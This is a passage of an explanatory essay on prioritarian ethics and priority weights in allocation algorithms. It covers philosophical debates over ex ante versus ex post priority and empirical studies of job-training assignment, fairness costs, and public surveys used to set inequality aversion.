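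Parfit replies that prioritarians can give weight to people's expected levels as well as their final ones. The risky treatment gives Jack a life expectancy of 75 when he is the only patient, but 65 when Jill shares the gamble, while hers rises to 80. The reason for taking the risk is therefore weaker in the second case, and may no longer be strong enough. This answers the objection, but prioritarians must now decide how much weight to give expected levels relative to final ones, and Parfit only partly answers that question.

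Parfit also doubts that the number of people can matter as much as the objection requires. Suppose one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, but we can't tell which. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or raise whoever is at 80 to 91. The second option gives both men the higher expected level, yet Otsuka agrees that we should choose the first. If Ted didn't exist, Tom would still face the same risks and possible benefits. Parfit asks why the expected gain would justify the second option to Tom in that case but not when Ted exists.

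Otsuka answers that without Ted, Tom could not complain that someone better off got the benefit instead of him. That is a real difference, but it depends on comparing Tom with Ted, and prioritarians deny that such comparisons matter in themselves.

A prioritarian might try to remove the problem by letting the weights cancel out whenever only one person exists. Rabinowicz uses Robinson Crusoe and Friday to show a flaw in a formula that does this. With the square-root function, the formula adds the square roots of people's levels, squares the total, and then averages over the outcomes. When Robinson is alone, he gets 5 from the safe option and an expected 5.2 from the gamble, so he should gamble. If Friday is also there, at level 1 whatever Robinson does, the safe option scores 10.47 and the gamble 10.27, so Robinson should take the safe option, even though his choice makes no difference to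 Friday. Rabinowicz concludes that prioritarians should accept that morality and self-interest can conflict even for someone who is alone.

For systems that serve many people, the objection probably has less practical effect than this debate suggests. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim about the single patient assumes that we set aside how well off everyone else is. In *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011) also discuss a group in which nobody yet knows who will develop which impairment. They still think the case against treating the slight impairment is decisive, though weaker than it would be if we knew who would develop which. A hospital system that treated each patient as an isolated gamble would not account for this, because its thousands of separate decisions would together leave many people very severely impaired.

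### Which premise of Harsanyi's theorem to give up

Broome's challenge to priority is more general. It starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto. Broome restated the theorem in 1991 in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer, and this version seems to rule out giving priority to the worse-off.

Rabinowicz describes the one gap that Broome found, which is close to Sen's objection that utilities may not measure well-being. Utilities measure well-being only if a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average of its outcomes, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. A prioritarian could deny this hypothesis and again take utility to be the square root of well-being. The toss between 9.4 and 1 is then worth only 4.13 to each person, because the square root of 4.13 is the average of the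 square roots of 9.4 and 1. Option 2 therefore gives both people a worse prospect, so rejecting it doesn't violate ex ante Pareto.

Broome doubted that this was a viable position, and Karsten Jensen developed the criticism. Utility and well-being would put all of a person's prospects in the same order, so we could not use her choices between gambles to distinguish the two. We would need some other way to measure the size of a benefit. We could try to judge directly whether one change in a person's life does her more good than another, but Rabinowicz doubts that we can make enough of these judgements with the required precision.

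In 1991 Broome went further and claimed that the size of a benefit is just the amount it counts in the overall ranking, which would make priority meaningless. He later withdrew this claim, because it makes sense to say that the same amount of good is better if it goes to one person than to another. The measurement problem remains, but it is a weaker objection.

Rabinowicz accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis and gives up ex ante Pareto. We can then use people's gambles to measure their well-being, without a second measure. He keeps the Pareto principle for outcomes, so an outcome is better if everyone is in fact better off. He rejects it for prospects because he thinks priority weights are moral weights, which help decide how much a person's good matters but not which gamble is good for her.

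In the earlier fruit example, ex ante Pareto made an apple for Ann morally equal to a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. With the square-root function, Rabinowicz would value the apple at √0.6, or about 77% of a banana, because the gamble might leave her with the coconut.

David McCarthy draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He denies that ex post priority is a genuine alternative to utilitarianism and thinks ex ante priority is defensible, though for very different reasons than prioritarians usually give. Ex ante priority keeps ex ante Pareto but drops the premise that the moral ranking obeys expected utility theory. Under that theory, if (9.4, 1) and (1, 9.4) are both worse than (5, 5), a coin toss between them must also be worse than (5, 5).

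| Position | Bernoulli's hypothesis | Moral ranking obeys expected utility theory | Ex ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Priority as Broome reads it | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ex post priority (Rabinowicz) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ex ante priority (McCarthy) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Ex ante Pareto is probably the easiest of these premises to give up when the risks fall on different people. In the case of Tom and Ted, as Parfit points out, the option with the higher expected level for both men is certain to be worse for one of them, and we know that he will be the one who is badly off. Rejecting the premise here therefore doesn't violate the principle that we shouldn't choose what is worse for everyone, and the premise seems compelling because it resembles that principle. We can't give this defence when a choice affects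 only one person, so rejecting the premise is then harder to justify.

### How coarse predictions flatten the weights

A system has to deal with uncertainty about how well off people already are, as well as about what might happen to them. Suppose two people are at levels 2 and 10 but look alike in the data, so the model predicts 6 for both. With ε = 1, their priority weights should be 1/2 and 1/10, so the worse-off person should count five times as much. If the system calculates weights from predicted levels, both people get the same weight, 1/6.

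No method can favour the right person if we can't distinguish the two from the data. But the choice between ex ante and ex post weights still affects how these two compare with everyone else. Suppose a third person's records correctly show that she is at 4.

| Person | Correct weight | Weight at the predicted level | Average weight of people who look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2, poor records | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
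| At 4, good records | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At 10, poor records | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

If the system has one unit of benefit to give, weighting by predicted levels gives it to the person at 4. Ex post priority averages the weights instead of the levels, so the unit goes to one of the two people with poor records. The system can't tell which of them is at 2, but an even chance of reaching that person is worth more than a certain benefit to someone at 4. With ε = 2, the average weight of the two people who look alike is 0.13, compared with 0.03 at their predicted level, and the ratio between these weights grows with ε.

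Weighting by predicted levels therefore removes the priority for the worse-off where the data are poorest. Someone at level 2 gets a weight of 1/2 if their records are good but only 1/6 if their records are poor, which puts them behind a person at level 5 with good records. Badly-off people may tend to have worse records if they have had less contact with clinics, banks or employers. In that case, a system designed to favour them will fail many of them.

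An ex ante prioritarian could object that the two people with poor records don't face a gamble. One is at 2 and the other at 10, and the uncertainty is only in the system's data. On this view, expected levels should reflect the risks people really face, not gaps in a database. This restriction is sensible, but it means that ex ante priority doesn't justify using a predicted level just because the model produces no other number. Parfit's view of Tom and Ted supports the same conclusion, since he thinks it makes no moral difference that we don't know which of them is worse off.

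Developers can correct much of the problem by training the model to predict the weight itself. With ε = 1, the target would be 1 divided by a person's level, and the best prediction for the two people who look alike would be 0.30. If the benefit also varies with a person's level, the model has to predict the weight multiplied by the benefit. For example, if some help would raise the person at 2 by two units and do nothing for the person at 10, multiplying the average weight by the average benefit gives 0.30. The correct average of weight times benefit is 0.50, because the whole benefit goes to the person with the larger weight.

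This correction depends on the recorded levels being accurate. If two people are both at 6, but a careless survey records one at 2 and the other at 10, the average of the recorded weights is still 0.30, which is 80% too high. Dividing by the level also means that small errors near zero can change the weight greatly. A person at 1 who is recorded at 0.1 gets ten times the correct weight. So a developer needs to know how much of the variation between similar-looking people is real, which usually means measuring some of them twice or checking a sample more carefully.

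A system may also be able to help the worse-off person without knowing who she is. Suppose it can fund either a service that would raise whoever is at level 2 by one unit or one that would raise whoever is at level 10 by 1.2 units. If it gives both people the weight for level 6, it picks the second service. Ex post priority strongly favors the first, because a unit at level 2 counts about five times as much as a unit at level 10. This repeats the choice between Tom and Ted, and here a better rule changes who gets help even though the predictions are no more accurate.

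Even a system that uses ex post weights has to choose what to count as a final outcome. Rabinowicz points out that what we call an outcome usually still contains uncertainty, and that a prioritarian who treats outcomes and prospects differently needs outcomes that settle every relevant fact. No dataset records outcomes that complete. If a system counts a patient's health after one year as the final outcome, it gives the same weight to all patients with the same score, even though they may have very different lives ahead of them.

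## What priority costs in total benefit

A priority weight changes a decision only when someone better off would have gained more, so every change it makes lowers the total benefit. The loss can be any size in an invented example, such as Dolores and the gelato, but in a real system it depends on who gains most from what the system distributes. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026) estimates the loss for an algorithm that assigns job seekers to training programmes.

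### Assigning job seekers to programmes

The data cover 62,475 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers sent 858 of them to vocational training, 905 to computer courses, 1,504 to language courses and 11,610 to job search assistance. The other 47,598 had no programme. The outcome is the number of months each person was then employed.

Each person experienced only one of these five options, so the researchers had to estimate the other four results. For each option, one machine-learning model predicts months in employment from a person's work history, income, qualifications and other characteristics. A second model predicts how likely a caseworker was to choose that option for that person. The researchers use the second model to correct the first. If someone did better on a course than predicted, the difference counts for more when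 people like them rarely took that course.

The algorithm then picks the assignments that score highest on the isoelastic function, applied ex ante to each person's predicted months of employment. No programme can take more people than it did in reality, so the algorithm often has to take a place from one person to give it to another.

Suppose the last place on a course would raise either one person from 5 months to 10 or another from 15 to 22. With ε = 0, the second person gets it, because seven months is more than five. With ε = 1, the first person gets it, because doubling someone's months counts for more than increasing them by about half.

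To evaluate the assignments, Körtner and Bach compared each person's predicted months of work under their assignment with the months predicted without a programme. They divided people into quarters by the second figure, so the worst-off quarter are those predicted to work least without a programme. The table shows average gains in months.

| ε | Worst-off quarter | Second | Third | Best-off quarter | Everyone |
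|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising ε from 0 to 1 increases the worst-off quarter's gain by 30% and lowers the average gain by about 6%. The other three quarters together lose about 1.4 months for each extra month the worst-off quarter gains.

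This loss rises from about 1.2 months for each of the first two steps in the table to 1.5 for the third and 2.1 for the last. Rounding makes these figures rough, but we should expect the rise, because a mild weight makes only the exchanges that lose the least total benefit relative to what the worse-off gain. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) similarly prove that decision-makers who trade profit for social welfare gain less welfare from each further unit of profit they give up.

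### Why the cost was low

The most effective programmes helped the people with the worst prospects most. The table shows each programme's average effect, in months of employment, compared with no programme.

| Programme | Worst-off quarter | Second | Third | Best-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | 6.44 | 4.30 | 2.63 | −0.13 |
| Computer course | 5.21 | 3.97 | 3.35 | 1.05 |
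| Language course | 1.66 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.23 |
| Job search assistance | 0.67 | −0.87 | −1.63 | −2.19 |

Maximising total gains, with no extra weight on the worse-off (ε = 0), already gave the worst-off quarter more than half of the total gain from these programmes. Körtner and Bach had been concerned that it would favour people who were already doing well. Giving the worse-off more weight (ε = 1) therefore changed the assignments of only 6% of people, including 14% of the worst-off quarter and 2% of the best-off.

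The researchers ran simulations to see what would happen with other programmes. They kept people's real prospects and the total number of places, but replaced the four programmes with a single imaginary one and varied who gained most from it. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Who gains most | Average gain, ε = 0 | Average gain, ε = 1 | Loss | Worst-off quarter's gain, ε = 0 | Worst-off quarter's gain, ε = 1 | Months others lose per month gained |
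|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse-off | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2.1% | 2.43 | 3.01 | 1.1 |
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.86 | 10.5% | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.4 |
| The better-off | 0.86 | 0.66 | 22.8% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 2.0 |

When the better-off gain most, priority reduces the total benefit by over a fifth. But at ε = 0.5, the loss in this case is only 2.8%, less than the 3.5% when there is no pattern, because the weight isn't yet strong enough to move many places. The worst-off quarter gains only 0.10 months. A small loss may therefore mean that priority helps the worst-off with little reduction in the total, or that it is doing very little, so a designer needs to look at both the loss and the worst-off quarter's gain.

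All the Swiss gains are predictions, calculated from the same estimates used to assign people to courses. If the model overestimates what a course would do for someone, the algorithm is more likely to give that person a place, and the evaluation then counts the overestimate as a real gain. This probably makes the average gain look too high at every ε, but its effect on the estimated loss in total benefit from prioritizing the worse-off is unclear. The published confidence intervals don't account for errors in the models.

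The estimates also assume that the recorded characteristics include everything that affected both a caseworker's choice and a person's later employment. If caseworkers sent unusually motivated people to vocational training, the estimates will overstate how much the training helped. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that this kind of assumption can matter a great deal. In its application, extra concern for the worst outcomes substantially changed the allocation for a planner who allowed for unrecorded reasons for selection, but made no real difference for one who ignored them.

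The data are also over twenty years old. A computer course may have helped people with poor prospects much more in 2003 than a similar course would now.

### Priority and equal gains

The algorithm's objective didn't use citizenship or gender, but it still affected groups differently. Körtner and Bach compared foreign citizens whose native language wasn't German, French or Italian with everyone else, mostly Swiss citizens.

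| Average gain in months | Foreign citizens | Swiss citizens and others | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| ε = 1 | 1.47 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.71 |

The gap in gains between the citizenship groups more than tripled, from 0.25 to 0.83 months. Foreign citizens had worse prospects without a programme, so a rule that favours people with poor prospects gave places to more of them. The gap between men and women grew much less, because their prospects were more alike.

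This result would be worse under a parity constraint on gains. Researchers have proposed a limit modelled on the four-fifths rule, a guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring. If that limit required each group to gain at least 80% as much as the other, the assignments would narrowly miss it at ε = 0 (77%) and fall far short at ε = 1 (44%). To comply, the algorithm would have to move gains from foreign citizens to people who were already likely to work more.

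The result would be different under a constraint on total months of employment, because larger gains for the group that starts behind help it catch up. So before an agency applies a parity test to a system that gives priority to the worse-off, it has to decide whether it wants groups to gain equally or end up in more equal positions.

### Ranking people by need alone

Many agencies predict how people would fare without help and serve those with the worst predictions first. They don't estimate how much each person would gain from the help. Employment services have used algorithms to predict job seekers' prospects since the 1990s.

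This ranking works well if the people in greatest need also gain most, but often they don't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a study of unemployment services in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much people benefited. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and concluded that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". In an earlier version (2022), they had found it generally unattractive even with highly redistributive preferences, and warned that simpler prediction models could lead a planner to different conclusions.

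*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) also found that choosing people by their expected gain consistently produced better outcomes than choosing them by risk, except for policymakers with an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. But the simulations behind this result used more accurate estimates of people's gains than the researchers could get from real data, which often contained too little information to predict who would benefit.

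These findings are evidence against ranking by need alone, and only indirectly against priority weights. Ranking by need alone would give a place on a programme to someone in great need who would gain nothing from it, ahead of someone slightly better off whose life the programme would transform. With a priority weight, the person who would gain nothing doesn't get a place. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) used an inequality-averse objective to allocate help to people seeking to reverse an algorithm's unfavourable decision. This could raise the lowest results significantly while reducing the total only marginally.

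Ranking by need may still be the best rule available to an agency that can't estimate gains, but the agency can't tell how much benefit it is giving up.

### The price of a guaranteed share

Operations researchers call the fraction of total benefit lost to a fairness rule the price of fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) traces the term to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues. *The Price of Imposing Vertical Equity Through Asymmetric Outcome Constraints* (Breugem and Van Wassenhove, 2022) studies the price of vertical equity, or treating people differently according to their needs or claims. The rule it studies guarantees a group a minimum share of the total benefit. For example, a donor might require that at least 40% of a charity's clients come from a priority group.

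They prove an upper limit on the price. With two groups, only one of which has a guaranteed share s, it simplifies to

largest possible loss = sO / (P + sO)

where P is the most that the priority group could gain if the organisation focused on it alone, and O is the same figure for the other group. With a guaranteed share of half, the loss can be at most 50% if the priority group could gain only half as much as the other. It can be at most 33% if they could gain equally, and 20% if the priority group could gain twice as much. The true loss is often far below the limit.

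Breugem and Van Wassenhove applied this to a family-planning organisation whose teams visit remote and low-income areas in a large African country. They treated the half of the sites with the highest proportion of young women as priority sites. Serving only those sites reduced the total number of clients by 10% to almost 50%, depending on the region and on how quickly the number of new clients fell with repeated visits to a site.

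In the more rural of the two regions, priority sites had more clients per visit than the others, but giving them full priority could still substantially reduce the total number of clients. Among equally busy sites, dropping half and visiting the rest twice as often keeps 60% of the clients if doubling the visits to a site brings in 20% more clients, and 85% if it brings in 70% more. Priority therefore reduces total benefit more when the benefits of extra help to the same people or places diminish quickly.

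These losses are measured in the number of clients, not in well-being. If a young woman with no other access to contraception gains more from a visit than the average client, the loss in well-being is smaller than the loss in clients.

Their other application, to COVID-19 vaccines, measures benefit by deaths prevented. In the American data they used, people aged 85 and over were nearly three times as likely to die as those aged 75 to 84, and nearly seven times as likely as those aged 65 to 74. Reserving scarce doses for the oldest group lost at most 0.5% of the achievable benefit, while giving all three groups equal numbers of doses lost up to 49%. Strict priority lost so little because the people at greatest risk also gained most from a dose.

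Like a parity constraint, a guaranteed share can lead to levelling down. Suppose a charity serves 40 priority clients and 80 others, and a donor demands that priority clients make up 40% of those served. The charity can comply by turning away 20 of the others. Breugem and Van Wassenhove recognise that their rule can select wasteful outcomes like this. They suggest a second step that restores any benefit the organisation can provide without making anyone worse off, although the charity would then miss its 40% target again.

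### When there is too little to give

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine how prioritisation tools in public agencies distribute help when most applicants will get none. They compare strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with weighted shares, which give each category a fixed part of the budget so that none is left out entirely.

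The example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024, and both rules favour families over single adults. If there is housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking gives all of it to families. Refugee status isn't part of the rule, but more refugees are in families, so 5.5% of refugee claimants get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. A policymaker may see a gap of about one percentage point, while a person waiting for housing may see that refugees are 26% more likely to get it. If 70% of the budget goes to families and 30% to single adults, refugees are 13% more likely to get housing.

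Moon and Guha argue that strict ranking can make the relative gap between groups grow explosively as resources become scarcer. This happens only when one group is almost absent from the categories that get help. In the shelter example, the relative gap stops growing once only families get housing, however few places are left.

The study measures who gets help but not how much they benefit, so strict ranking could produce more total benefit than weighted shares if families gain more from housing, and less if single adults do. The 70/30 split is also arbitrary. In Moon and Guha's simple version of weighted shares, places go unused when a category's share is larger than the number of people in it. Their example shows that a single adult has no chance under strict ranking when places are this scarce, even if housing would help them far more than it would help any family, but it doesn't show that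 weighted shares are better overall.

### When priority is cheap and when it is expensive

Suppose a system can give one place to either of two people. The worse-off person would gain L, the better-off person would gain H, and each unit of the worse-off person's gain counts w times as much as a unit of the other's. There are three possibilities:

| Gains | Who gets the place | Cost of priority |
|---|---|---|
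| H is no larger than L | The worse-off person, even without a weight | None |
| H is between L and w × L | The worse-off person, because of the weight | H − L |
| H is larger than w × L | The better-off person, despite the weight | None |

Giving priority to the worse-off lowers total benefit only when a place goes to a worse-off person who would gain less from it than a better-off person would. With a weight of w = 2 on the worse-off person's gain, this happens only if they would gain more than half as much, so the loss is always less than half of the better-off person's gain. A strict ranking or a guaranteed share has no such limit, so either can greatly reduce total benefit when the people it favours gain little.

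Giving priority to the worse-off therefore sacrifices little total benefit when they gain most, as with vocational training in Switzerland and vaccines for the very old. It sacrifices a lot when the better-off gain moderately more and the weight is steep enough to override the difference in many cases. The trade-off arises only when there are too few places for everyone. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) quotes earlier work on job seekers suggesting that the size of the trade-off may depend on how a programme's effects relate to the characteristics that matter for equity.

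Before choosing ε, an agency can compare the estimated gains of people with different prospects. If a programme does little for people with poor prospects, a larger ε will give them more places but not much more benefit. Körtner and Bach conclude that such an agency needs better programmes, because an algorithm can only redistribute the gains that the programmes produce.

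## Who sets the strength of the weight, and on what evidence

Axioms can narrow the choice of function, but somebody still has to pick ε. A designer can ask the public, infer a value from officials' past decisions, or ask people to choose without knowing how the choice will affect them. If the designer does none of these, the weight depends on whatever system makes the allocation, which may be a language model.

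### Asking the public

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, report an online survey of 965 Americans in March 2023. They asked respondents to suppose that the richest fifth of people could expect 72 years of healthy life and the poorest fifth 58, and then to choose between two government programmes in each of seven questions. Programme A always added seven healthy years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three for the richest, but its gain for the poorest fell from eight years in the first question to two in the last.

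Someone who cares only about total health picks B in the first question, is indifferent in the second, where both programmes add ten years, and picks A after that. Someone who gives priority to the poorest keeps picking B for longer, and where they switch to A determines their ε.

| Indifferent when B gives the poorest | Total years given up | ε | Weight on the poorest (richest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
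| 7 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 3 years | 4 | Infinite (maximin) | Infinite |

The median respondent had an ε of 9.1 and so gave the poorest fifth a weight of 7.2. The 95% confidence interval for ε is 4.5 to 9.7, which corresponds to weights of about 2.6 to 8.

The questions are too coarse to support such an exact figure. People in the median category preferred B when it gave the poorest four years, but preferred A when B gave the poorest three years, the same number as A. Their ε could therefore be anything above 6.2. The 9.1 comes from assuming that they would have been indifferent at 3.5 years, halfway between the two. If they would instead have been indifferent at 3.25 years, ε would be about 12 and the weight about 14.

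Only 35 of the 440 people with usable answers were in the median category. Another 132 chose A every time, even in the first question, where B added more health in total. A further 154 chose B every time, including in the last question, where B was worse for both groups. No value of ε fits these 154 people, because they were willing to level down.

| | US | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the richest | 32.7% | 15.6% | 21.1% |
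| Give the poorest a higher, but limited, weight | 20.7% | 51.0% | 35.7% |
| Would level down | 40.9% | 27.0% | 39.5% |

Some of this polarisation may come from people who clicked the same answer throughout to finish quickly, but leaving out all 286 people who did that keeps the median in the same category. More seriously, Shimamoto and colleagues had to exclude over half of the original sample for inconsistent answers, such as switching back and forth between the programmes. People who spent longer on the questionnaire also chose lower weights. The median weight was 2.6 among the 104 who took at least 15 minutes, not counting an explanatory video.

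The questions also described the groups as rich and poor. People generally object more to health inequality between rich and poor groups than to the same inequality between people whose social position they don't know. Part of the 7.2 may therefore be a response to poverty rather than to poor health, in which case it would be a mistake to use the full figure as a priority weight based on health alone.

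### Why the same parameter gives different weights

The isoelastic weight is the ratio between two groups' levels, raised to the power ε. In the American survey that ratio was 1.24, which gives a substantial weight only if ε is large. Incomes differ so much more that a small ε is enough.

| Ratio between levels | Weight if the parameter is 1 | Weight if the parameter is 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (healthy years in the survey) | 1.24 | 7.2 |
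| 2 | 2 | About 560 |
| 10 (a large income gap) | 10 | Over a billion |

An η of 1 gives a larger weight across a tenfold income gap than an ε of 9.1 gives in the health survey. The parameters alone therefore don't show that people care nine times as much about health inequality as economists do about income inequality. Also, only ε expresses a moral judgement. A designer who applied the survey's 9.1 to income would in effect have chosen maximin.

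Even within health, the weight depends on how the analyst measures health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) compared several measures for England, using the same health survey and death records. At ε = 10, close to an earlier estimate of 10.95 for the English public, the weight on the most deprived fifth ranged from 4.79 to 21.69 across the three measures that take illness into account.

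| Measure of lifetime health | Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | Weight at ε = 1 | Weight at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 78.3 years | 84.6 years | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| Adjusted for quality of life | 66.4 | 77.6 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Years without disability | 53.4 | 69.4 | 1.30 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.4 | 70.0 | 1.36 | 21.69 |

The last two measures give higher weights because they count a year with a disability, or in less than good health, as zero, the same as being dead. The quality-adjusted measure gives such a year partial credit, so the gap between rich and poor areas is smaller. The cruder measures are easier to obtain, especially in poorer countries, so an analyst may have to use them. Skarda and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros and ones with the average quality of life of people in each state, then subtracting a little more from the value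 for the unhealthy state because illness is more burdensome in deprived areas.

Shimamoto and colleagues cite evidence that survey respondents pay relatively little attention to the starting gap or the exact size of the inequality. If people would give roughly the same answers whether the poorest fifth started at 58 years or 65, their answers imply something closer to a fixed weight than a fixed ε. An agency could then reuse the weight of about 7 more safely than the ε of 9.1. But a fixed weight would lack the main attraction of a priority weight, which is that it falls as the gap closes.

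A single ε also rules out a view many people might hold, that the importance of inequality depends on how much is at stake. The isoelastic function ranks two options the same way after every level in both is multiplied by ten. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops welfare functions that drop this requirement, so that inequality can matter more, or less, when more is at stake. For example, someone could accept unequal waiting times to reduce the total wait but refuse the same proportional inequality in years of life. To represent that person, a designer would need a function whose inequality aversion rises with the stakes.

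### How NICE treats public preferences

NICE refuses to use numerical weights for deprivation partly because studies of what the public would support give very different results. The American survey, for example, produced a weight of 7.2, but only 2.6 among slower respondents. Suppose a programme would give 10 QALYs to the poorest fifth and take 40 from the richest. The gain counts as 72 with the higher weight, so the programme passes, but as 26 with the lower one, so it fails.

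The usual reply is that leaving out a weight amounts to setting it to 1, and the evidence for 1 is no better. Only 1.4% of the American respondents cared about total health alone. About two-thirds were willing to give up some total health to reduce inequality, as were about four-fifths in the UK and Japan. This is a good argument for giving the poorest some extra weight, but not for any particular number. An agency could test a range of weights to see whether its decision changes, which would show where better evidence is worth paying for.

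NICE gives extra weight to treatments for severe diseases, but a survey of the public suggests that its cut-offs for severity are too high. In OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, 990 people compared health gains for patients with different proportional shortfalls, meaning the share of their remaining healthy life that they would lose. Respondents thought that a disease became severe at a shortfall of about 50% and very severe at about 65%, whereas NICE starts its extra weights at 85% and 95%. As the shortfall rose, the value they gave to treatment levelled off at about 1.7 times the value of treating patients with a 20% shortfall, which matches NICE's highest weight.

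The drug industry's trade body commissioned and paid for the study, and it has an interest in the result. That isn't a reason to dismiss the answers. But with lower severity cut-offs, more of the patients who lose care because money is spent on a new medicine would also count as severely ill, and NICE doesn't apply its severity weights to their losses.

NICE has held its own public dialogue on severity and decided against any immediate change. It plans a large survey in England to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and whether the kind of health loss matters as well as its size. It also recommends that public values guide future decisions, rather than the priorities of groups with financial or other interests in the weights.

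### Inferring weights from past decisions

An analyst can infer the weights from what governments do instead of asking people hypothetical questions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) did this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of their PROGRESA study. Mexico ranked poor households for cash transfers and chose at random which villages would start first. By comparing early and late villages, the researchers estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking, given those gains.

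The weight for indigenous households was 11.7% lower than the weight for other households. With equal weights, the programme would have favoured indigenous households even more.

The estimated weights favoured poorer, larger and less educated households. Each 1% rise in income lowered a household's weight by 0.14%, so a household with a tenth of another's income had about 1.4 times the weight per unit of well-being. This priority is mild, but it adds to a much stronger one that Björkegren and colleagues assumed by using the logarithm of consumption to measure well-being from consumption. The logarithm already makes an extra peso worth ten times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much. If they had counted pesos instead, most of that tenfold difference would have appeared in the estimated weights.

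They also asked 315 Mexican residents in 2021 which households should get help. The residents' weights were mostly close to those inferred from the programme, although both sets were imprecise. The same method, applied to the formula the government adopted in 2003, gave much less priority to low-income households and showed no clear difference for indigenous households. An analyst who wants to use the government's values therefore has to specify which year's values they mean.

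It isn't clear that these were anyone's values. Officials classified households as poor by income, then used a statistical formula to predict that classification from other characteristics. Nobody had to decide how much an indigenous household's well-being should count, and officials couldn't have known the programme's effects before it began. The health estimates also suggest that we shouldn't take such results too literally. The best-fitting weights imply that the government slightly preferred children to be ill, although the margin of error is wide enough to include the opposite preference.

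Inferring weights this way is most useful as an audit. If officials learn that their rule gives a group less weight than they intended, they can change the rule. But using the inferred weights to design the next programme would repeat any mistakes in the first.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how many of a policymaker's decisions an algorithm would need to observe to learn the policymaker's welfare function. It assumes that the policymaker maximises a weighted power mean, which is closely related to the isoelastic function described earlier, and that the algorithm knows how much each person benefits from each option.

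Each decision only puts a limit on ε. In the two-person example, someone who picks (6, 16) over (4, 20) must have an ε above 0.54. If the same person then picks (5.5, 20) over (6, 16), their ε must be below about 1.83. Further decisions narrow the range only if the options are close enough that the choice depends on where ε falls within it.

The researchers prove that the number of decisions needed grows slowly with the number of people if everyone has the same weight, but roughly in proportion to the number of people if the algorithm must also learn each person's weight. They tested the method with the preferences of 18 people involved in a food charity, but they simulated the policymaker's judgements from a function they had chosen themselves, so the method hasn't yet recovered a real policymaker's ε. It recovered the chosen function more accurately when there were more decisions and less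 noise in them.

Estimates of the exponent also varied more in the test with a strong priority for the worse-off (equivalent to ε = 2.62) than in a test where the exponent favoured the better-off. This is likely because, once the lowest levels dominate the score, raising ε further changes few decisions. It is therefore hard to tell a steep weight from a very steep one, as in the American survey, but the difference often won't matter for choices like the ones observed.

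### Choosing without knowing your position

People's answers can reflect their own interests. In the Japanese version of the health survey, respondents with lower incomes were more averse to inequality. The thought experiments of Rawls and Harsanyi remove this influence by having people choose without knowing their own positions, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance.

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran an experiment in which people played a group game of gathering resources, with some members starting from better positions than others. Participants chose the rule an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. One rule aimed for the largest group total, and the other gave priority to the worst-off member. Participants who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off than those who did.

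The experiment supports the idea that self-interest affects which rule people want. It can't determine ε, because a choice between two rules shows only whether someone's ε is above or below a threshold. Researchers could get closer with choices between specific outcomes. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being A or B and picks (6, 16) over (4, 20). They have accepted an average of 11 instead of 12 to raise the worst result from 4 to 6, which again implies an ε above 0.54.

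But that number measures how cautious the person is about their own prospects. A veil of ignorance removes the difference that Otsuka and Voorhoeve emphasise between risking a loss for one's own gain and risking one for someone else's. If the levels measure well-being, Harsanyi would expect a self-interested person to choose the higher average anyway.

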